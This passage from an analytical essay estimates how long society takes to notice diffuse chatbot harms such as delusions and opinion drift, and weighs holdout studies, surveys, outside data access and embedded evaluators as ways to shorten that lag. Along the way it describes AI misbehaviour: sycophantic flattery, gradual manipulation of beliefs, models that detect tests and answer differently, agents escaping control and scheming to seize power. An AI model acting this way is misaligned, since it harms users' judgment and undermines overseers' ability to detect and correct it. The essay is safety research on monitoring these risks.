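A delay matters more if the technology changes a lot in the meantime. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, the evaluation organisation METR estimated the length of software task that each model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The estimate was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, the leading model when Østergaard's editorial appeared in August 2023. For OpenAI's o3, released a few weeks before the wide press coverage of 2025, it was 121 minutes, about 35 times as long. METR later lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, but even if o3's fell by the full 20%, it would still be about 28 times GPT-4's.

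The horizon rose 35-fold, or about 5.1 doublings, in the 20 to 21 months between the editorial and the press coverage, so it doubled roughly every four months. Barak assumes a slower rate, with the horizon quadrupling every year, or doubling every six months. The table applies both rates to different measures of the chatbot delay. The longest starts when the editorial appeared in print, in November 2023.

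| Delay | Length | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails to OpenAI's leaders until press coverage | About 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Emails until OpenAI's first published estimates | About 7 months | 3.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Printed editorial until press coverage | 18 months | 23 times | 8 times |

The figure of 23 comes from 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 doublings, since 2 to the power 4.5 is about 22.6. Because growth is exponential, a delay nine times as long allows far more than nine times the growth. The result therefore depends heavily on whether we assume people took two months or 18 to notice the chatbot harms.

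These figures concern software tasks and do not measure influence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that extra training for persuasion and well-chosen instructions increased persuasiveness more than making a model larger did, so persuasion could improve faster or slower than coding. The horizon is more useful for estimating what systems people would be using when they noticed a harm. By the time they noticed one that began with a chatbot answering questions, its successors might be running companies' daily work, which would make them harder to switch off.

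AI that automates AI research could make the same delay more harmful. The philosopher William MacAskill's best guess, quoted in *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, is that full automation would compress three to five years of progress at current rates into one year. An 18-month lag would then cover four and a half to seven and a half years of progress. He describes this acceleration as more muted than some people predict, but takes much larger ones seriously. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that at such a pace institutions would have no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error, and that people need to prepare some solutions in advance.

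More capable AI could also help people notice and respond sooner, shrinking the lag as progress accelerated. It would probably speed up analysis, since a model can already read a million conversations in a short time, but it is less likely to speed up the slowest parts of the process. A two-year study of how people's values change takes two years however good the analyst is, and better AI does not make legislatures meet more often.

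### The harms that nobody has noticed

We know the lag only for harms that somebody has already noticed, and these tend to be the ones noticed quickly. This limits how far we can rely on the chatbot delay, as we have so far, to estimate how long diffuse harms take to notice.

Suppose many different harms all begin on the same day, and the time until people notice each one follows an exponential distribution with a mean of five years. This means that a harm nobody has noticed yet is equally likely to come to light in any given month, however long it has been going on. The share noticed within *t* years is:

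1 − e^(−t/5)

After three years, the share of harms that have been noticed is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%. An observer who averages the lags of the noticed harms gets about 16 months, although the true mean is 60 months. The other 55% are missing from the average because nobody knows they exist.

The next table repeats the calculation for other true means.

| True mean lag | Share of harms noticed within three years | Mean lag among those noticed |
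|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 10 months |
| 5 years | 45% | 16 months |
| 20 years | 14% | 18 months |

The average observed lag is nearly the same whether the true mean is five years or 20. Under these assumptions, it cannot exceed 18 months in a three-year window, because even when lags are extremely long, the few harms that come to light are spread evenly over the three years. An observed lag of about 18 months is therefore compatible with a typical lag of decades.

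The first harm people notice is an even worse guide. If ten independent harms began together with a mean lag of five years, people would notice the first after six months on average, and the last after more than 14 years. Delusions may have been the first serious psychological harm that people connected with chatbots because they were unusually easy to see.

The exponential distribution is a convenient assumption, and real harms did not all begin on the same day. Published cases may also be biased the other way, towards slow detection, because developers fix many faults within hours, before anyone writes about them. We are discussing chatbot delusions partly because the response seemed slow. Nobody can tell from one case which bias is stronger, but the bias towards quick detection should matter most for harms that people don't feel, since these can remain unnoticed indefinitely.

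### When influence affects the people who have to correct it

Influence over beliefs and values might weaken the judgment people need to notice and correct it. Most harms don't have this effect on the people who must respond to them. When a painkiller causes heart attacks, for example, cardiologists can still recognize that heart attacks are bad.

Yudkowsky opens *Irretrievability* with a mechanical example of an error that prevents its own correction. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. In case of trouble, its engineers had made it possible to send new software from Earth. But an update meant to help the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The battery fault had been manageable, but the mission ended because the lander could no longer receive updates, including one to undo the mistake.

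Public judgment would probably deteriorate more slowly than that. As an invented example, suppose 60% of people would agree today, if they saw good evidence, that some influence was harmful and that governments should stop it. Suppose also that the influence lowers this share by 2.5 percentage points a year. The share would fall to 52.5% after three years and 47.5% after five, when a democracy might choose to do nothing. The government could still change the law and the developer could still change the model, but a majority would no longer want them to. Influence could therefore set a deadline for acting without any AI system resisting correction.

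Small versions of this effect already exist. Users who adopted a false belief while talking to Claude rated those conversations above average, and people who had used a biased writing assistant kept their new opinions after researchers told them about the bias. Neither finding shows that societies lose their ability to correct mistakes. People who use AI less or not at all would keep their earlier views for a while, and disagreement between groups might draw attention to the change. This protection weakens as more people rely on similar assistants.

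Deciding what to correct is also philosophically difficult, because not every change of mind is damage. People whose values change after many good conversations may have learned something, and they would reject an attempt to restore their old views. To call the change a failure, somebody has to judge it by standards the influence hasn't altered, or show that it came about in a way people would have objected to beforehand. Otherwise, correcting it could itself be manipulation.

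### Why diffuse influence may still leave time

The same features that make diffuse influence hard to notice may give people more time to correct it. Carlsmith writes that AI systems could gain the power to disempower humanity through one system acting alone, several coordinating, or many seeking power separately over a short or long period. He thinks uncoordinated power-seeking is easier to avoid when it is spread over a long period, because people have more time to notice and correct each attempt. If one AI agent escapes control six months before another, people may have dealt with the first before they face the second.

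We find this persuasive for agents that escape, since someone can discover each escape. It is less persuasive for influence, which may not happen in separate attempts that people could catch. Extra time helps only if people use some of it to look for such influence. Still, a process that takes 20 years gives ordinary research a chance to detect it, and the people running the process don't need to get everything right at the start.

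Influence is also often reversible. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, most of AI's effect on political opinions faded within months. If that is typical, a developer who corrected a biased model would see most of the drift disappear without having to persuade anyone. But the consequences may outlast the opinions. If a small shift decided a referendum, the result would stand after the voters had drifted back. A reply in the *Irretrievability* discussion makes a comparable point about global warming, where people can try one measure after another but can't return to the starting point each time.

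Influence also doesn't have to end in a loss of control. Another commenter there argues that misalignment is a one-shot problem only if it produces systems that scheme to seize power. A model that flatters people or optimizes for the wrong measure of success may do great damage, but it won't resist when its developer replaces it. On this view, the important uncertainty is how likely an alignment failure is to produce scheming. Chatbot sycophancy looks like the milder kind of failure, since no chatbot appears to have pursued a long-term plan.

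That argument assumes that people will still want to replace the model and be able to. Gradual disempowerment could make that less likely, even without scheming. *AGI Ruin* also says that a system able to treat people as "manipulable machinery" through any two-way channel would be dangerous enough to bring on the first critical try. No current chatbot comes close to that level of control, but if one did, its influence would no longer be a slow problem that people could address later.

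### How much should one case change anyone's mind?

One case can't tell us how long diffuse harms usually take to notice, but it should count for something. Suppose a reader began by thinking it equally likely that people usually notice such harms within months and that they usually take years, when nobody is measuring them deliberately. Suppose the reader also thinks a delay like the chatbot one is twice as likely if people usually take years, say 60% against 30%. Then the probability that they usually take years becomes:

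(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.67

We think a change of about this size, from a half to two-thirds, is reasonable for someone who believes the harm began in 2023. Someone who thinks nearly all of it began in early 2025 should hardly change their view, or should become slightly more optimistic, because in that case people noticed the harm within weeks to months.

The case should change views about the first critical try much less, by perhaps a few percentage points. It provides some evidence about how long people take to notice, agree and respond, but almost none about how soon an AI system could do something irreversible or whether it would. Yudkowsky, Christiano and Barak could all have predicted a visible problem in a weak system, followed by a partial correction. If anything, the case supports Yudkowsky and Christiano's shared concern that institutions may respond slowly even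 when the evidence is available.

The chatbot delay should have more effect on how people interpret an absence of reports. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that chatbots are causing a particular unfelt harm, and three years pass without anybody reporting it. The probability falls to about 5% if such harms take a year to notice on average, but only to about 35% if they take five years. The chatbot delay makes the longer lag more plausible, so the absence of reports of a slow shift in people's values is weaker evidence that there isn't one.

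## What would shorten the lag?

To recognise a harm, people have to observe cases, connect them and attribute the pattern to the AI. A measure that helps with only one of these steps may not shorten the lag. Schemes for reporting harm, for example, help investigators connect cases but depend on people knowing they were harmed. For diffuse influence, a measure would also have to work when nobody had predicted what the influence would be.

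| Measure | Steps it helps with | Could it reveal an influence nobody predicted? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised holdout group | All three | Only if the survey happens to cover it |
| Repeated population surveys | Observing and connecting | Sometimes, but the cause would stay in doubt |
| The same questions put to many models | Observing what models favour, though not the effect on people | Yes, if it shows in short answers |
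| Outside access to usage data | Observing and connecting | Sometimes, if it shows in transcripts |

### A holdout group, worked through

A holdout group is a randomly chosen set of users who do not receive a change, so that researchers can compare them with those who do. Suppose a developer that is about to replace its chatbot's model invites users to join a year-long study. It randomly gives half the volunteers the new model, while the other half keep the old one. Everyone answers the same survey before the change and again after one, three, six and twelve months. The questions cover opinions, factual beliefs, wellbeing and reliance, such as how often people consult the chatbot before making a personal decision. News and election campaigns should affect both groups equally, so any difference in how their answers change is probably due to the model.

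By the sample-size rule used earlier, 40,000 people per group are enough to detect a one-point shift in an evenly divided opinion. The two groups together would be less than 0.01% of users if the chatbot has 1.2 billion a week. Surveying people before the change makes the test more sensitive, because analysts can adjust for differences in opinion that already existed. If the correlation between people's earlier and later answers is ρ, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.8, the developer would need only 14,400 people per group.

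A bigger sample also gives an earlier warning. Suppose the new model moves some opinion by a quarter of a point a month. With groups of 40,000, researchers could detect this after about four months, when the shift reaches one point. With groups of 160,000 they could detect it after two months, and with groups of 10,000 after eight.

Deciding what to ask is therefore a bigger obstacle than sample size. The developer could write 100 questions on varied subjects and give each participant a random 20, repeating the same 20 in every survey. With a threshold strict enough to avoid most false alarms, this would require about 465,000 people per group. A set of 1,000 questions would require six million per group. Together the groups would make up 1% of all users, which is probably too many to recruit. Because the developer knows what participants thought beforehand, it can also separately analyze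 people who began on each side of a question. That would show whether the chatbot strengthened what each user already believed, an effect that a comparison of averages would miss.

Dropout can make opinion appear to shift when it hasn't. Suppose opinion on a policy is evenly split in both groups and stays that way. If 60% of the policy's supporters on the new model answer the last survey but only 58% of its opponents do, support in that group will appear to be 50.8%. That false shift is almost as large as the real one the study is meant to detect. Paying participants would reduce dropout. Analysts can also correct for people's original opinions, but not for dropout caused by a change of mind.

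The groups will also influence each other, because people on the old model talk to people on the new one and read what they write with it. If 30% of the influence reaches the holdout group, a one-point effect would be measured as 0.7 points, and the developer would need about 82,000 people per group to detect it. Giving whole towns the same model would limit this spillover, but people in the same town tend to think alike, so each extra participant adds less information. With 1,000 participants per town and 1% of the variation in opinion lying between towns, each group would need about 440 towns. This design would also assign a model to many people who had not joined the study.

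Participants who know that the study is about political influence may watch for it, so the developer would have to describe the purpose in general terms when asking for consent and explain the rest afterwards. People who agree to a year of questions about their beliefs may also be less vulnerable than those who refuse. Another difficulty is that the old model may be more dangerous than the new one. A study that began when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o would have kept its holdout group on a model involved in many of the reported delusions. An outside committee would therefore need the power to stop the study early, as in drug trials.

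Even a perfectly run holdout study can't reveal an influence that both models share. Keeping a small group on one old model for several years would at least reveal gradual drift in later models. To measure the total effect, the developer could pay a third group to stop using chatbots for a few months, though these people would still live among chatbot users.

If OpenAI had set up such a study when it released GPT-4o in May 2024, it would probably have missed the delusions. A group of 40,000 would normally have about 11 first episodes of psychosis in a year, and even if the new model had doubled that number, the difference would have been less than two standard deviations. The study could have done better with emotional dependence. If the new model had doubled the share of people with heightened attachment, from 0.075% to the 0.15% that OpenAI estimated in 2025, groups of 40,000 could have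 detected the change, provided the survey identified such people as well as OpenAI's analysis of conversations did. By spring 2025 the comparison would also have included the combined effect of the updates that made ChatGPT more of a confidant.

### Surveys that don't need the developer

A university or national statistics office could survey the same people every year and ask permission to collect records of their chatbot use. If 10,000 people joined, half of them heavy users, researchers could detect a difference as small as about 2.8 percentage points between heavy and light users. Adjusting for each person's earlier answers, again assuming a correlation of 0.8, would lower that threshold to about 1.7 points.

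Attributing a change in someone's opinions to a chatbot is the hardest part, because people choose how much to use one. Researchers can track each person's answers as their chatbot use rises or falls, but a divorce, for example, might change both. They can make a better comparison when a developer releases a model in some countries months before others, though the countries will differ in other ways.

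General-purpose surveys might pick up an effect that no AI researcher had thought of, which a study designed to look for AI influence could miss. They already include questions about trust, religion, family and politics for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

A survey of 10,000 people in 2024 would have given little warning of delusions. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even at that rate, only about seven participants would have shown them. The survey might have found that heavy users were lonelier, but not whether chatbots made people lonely or lonely people sought out chatbots. Its main value would have come later, as a record, impossible to collect in retrospect, of what people thought before they used chatbots as much as they do now.

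### Asking many models the same questions

Outsiders can also test models directly. Each month, a research group could put the same contested questions to every leading chatbot, in many different wordings, and keep the answers. To detect that a model has gone from favouring one side 50% of the time to 52%, the group needs about 10,000 answers from each version of the model. Unlike a study of users, this testing requires no consent and has no dropouts.

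*IssueBench* used this approach for political writing and found that models' answers were closer to Democratic than Republican opinion. Repeating such a test would show when a model's answers changed and whether rival models were becoming more alike. It would not show whether users' opinions had changed, but it could help the designers of a holdout study choose which opinions to ask about.

The comparison would miss influence that develops over long conversations, and a model that detects the test might answer differently from usual. A model that misleads only susceptible users would also pass unless the testers posed as such users. If every model is biased in the same direction, the testers could mistake agreement for balance, so they would need to compare the answers with those of older models and with surveys of experts and the public.

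A monthly comparison in 2024 would probably have found some political lean and established how sycophantic ChatGPT was. If outsiders had kept running a test like Anthropic's from 2022, they might have noticed that the March 2025 version was more sycophantic, a month before the update that OpenAI withdrew. They still would not have known that some users were becoming delusional.

### Letting outsiders study how people use chatbots

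Outside researchers could search for harms the developer had not considered, and they would not have to read anyone's conversations to do it. A researcher could submit a question, the developer could run the analysis with a tool like Clio, and the researcher would receive only totals for large groups. An auditor would need to check that the developer had run the analysis honestly.

This access would probably have been the fastest way to find delusions in 2024. Østergaard had already described what to look for, and OpenAI held the conversations. Even if signs of psychosis or mania were only a tenth as common as OpenAI later estimated, a random sample of one million weekly users would have included about 70 people with them. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would also have produced about 10,000 false alarms for clinicians to review. The clinicians could have established that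 the cases existed and resembled one another, but not that ChatGPT had caused them.

For influence that nobody predicted, the main benefit is that more people with different suspicions could look through the transcripts. A psychiatrist, a political scientist and a priest would probably search for different things, though they would all still see only what a transcript records.

Researchers can get some data without the developer's help, as Jared Moore's team at Stanford did from 19 users. The team recommends that developers test whether models encourage delusions and add filters that flag harmful conversations, according to Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026). The team acknowledges that privacy concerns could prevent developers from using such filters.

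### What developers and the EU require on manipulation

Google DeepMind introduced a formal threshold for manipulation in September 2025. Under Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result. Google assesses new frontier models against its thresholds before their first public release, and a model that reaches one needs safeguards and a written argument that releasing it is acceptably safe. Google DeepMind (2026) connects the manipulation threshold to the randomised experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, so the threshold has at least some evidence from real people behind it.

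Diffuse influence could easily stay below this threshold. A model that moved a whole population by one point would not have changed most people's beliefs substantially. Google also classes manipulation as misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, which excludes unintended drift. In April 2026 it added lower warning levels for some other risks, including misalignment, but not for manipulation, whose threshold it still describes as exploratory.

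Google also argues that the risk of manipulation does not justify very costly protection against theft of the model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. This is reasonable as a point about theft, but society can defend itself against slow influence only after someone notices it.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. Its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would instead rely on its guidelines for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI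 might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

OpenAI has since brought the subject back in a weaker form. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. It sets three capability tiers for each of the other risks (hacking, weapons and loss of control) but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

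We think OpenAI is partly right, because slow influence appears only when people use a model for a long time. Tests before release also have a known weakness, which is that it is very hard to ensure their results apply outside the settings tested, as Alex Mallen, who studies loss-of-control risks at Redwood Research, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). But the framework's section on manipulation does not specify what OpenAI will measure or what finding would make it withdraw a model. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. An investigator looking for those would search for suspicious accounts and would have no reason to examine a model that slightly favoured one side with all its users.

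The most relevant published measurement is Anthropic's disempowerment study, by Sharma and colleagues. It was a research project, though, and set no level of disempowerment potential at which the company would delay a release. If Anthropic repeated the analysis for every new model and published the results, outsiders could at least see changes between models.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a general requirement. Providers of the most advanced models can use the code to comply with the EU's AI Act, but signing it is voluntary, according to its drafters on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Providers who follow it must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and look for others that could affect public health, safety or fundamental rights, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They must then judge whether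 each risk is acceptable and reduce it if it isn't.

The duty to look for other risks could cover a slow loss of independent judgment, but only if a provider thinks to look for it. Regulators are paying more attention to what happens after release. In July 2026 the European Commission's AI Office and the code's signatories discussed how information about real-world use could support monitoring, according to CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The AI Office could ask providers for holdout studies as part of this work, but so far it has only discussed how the information might help.

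### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". These evaluators could in principle check what a developer knows about how its chatbots affect users, but the agreements so far mostly cover other risks.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's work includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In October, six employees of METR received access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to narrow redactions that it can challenge in public. But it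 can't see customer data, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. That limit prevents METR from independently searching users' conversations for diffuse influence, though protecting customers' privacy is a good reason for it.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. That would help if the company had found a problem and kept quiet about it, but with diffuse influence, the company may not know about the problem either.

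OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The initial assessments concern models during training and internal use:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
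- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.

Apollo's work could help with a system that deliberately hides its influence. Transluce's work is the most relevant to unintended harm, because a reviewer can point out that a test is missing. Before the April 2025 update, a reviewer might have noticed that there was no sycophancy test. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a longer assessment in early 2027, which will cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

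Critics say the arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Access to those messages matters for the lag because staff can notice problems before any formal test detects them, as some at OpenAI did with sycophancy in spring 2025. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

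Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said that account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Deep access can still produce findings that outsiders could not get. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR began that project before the embedded programme, and Anthropic redacted much of the report. But someone had decided that the speed of development was worth measuring, and no evaluator has announced a similar study of how chatbots affect their users'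 beliefs.

### What monitoring could cost

A holdout study would create a record of what many identifiable people think about politics, religion and their own lives. Criminals could steal it, and a government could demand it. An independent organisation could hold the survey answers while the developer kept only the list of who had which model. Together they could produce results for whole groups without either seeing all the data. But if an opinion had shifted, the developer could not examine those users' conversations to find out why.

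False alarms waste time and damage credibility. At the usual 5% threshold, a survey of 1,000 questions would produce about 50 false alarms in every round. Repeating the study with new participants would remove nearly all of them, because only about one in 40 would recur in the same direction by chance. But the repeat might take several months, which would lengthen the lag the study was supposed to shorten. An early announcement that a chatbot was swaying voters could also affect an election, even if it later proved wrong.

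Monitoring beliefs could also become a way to influence them. A study that shows which version of a model moves support for a policy by one point also shows how to move it. A developer could use the findings to make its product more neutral, or sell the findings to a campaign. Even a well-meaning developer could do harm by training models to improve the survey results. A model that learned to raise reported wellbeing might make people more likely to say they were happy without making their lives better. Training on thumbs-up ratings seems to have encouraged flattery in a similar way.

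Developers could reduce this risk by keeping the results out of training and by having an outside body publish them, including results that show no effect. If there is a real shift in opinion, we think developers should usually stop the model from favouring one side and tell users what happened, but not try to move people back to their earlier opinions, since that would be another attempt to influence them without their agreement.
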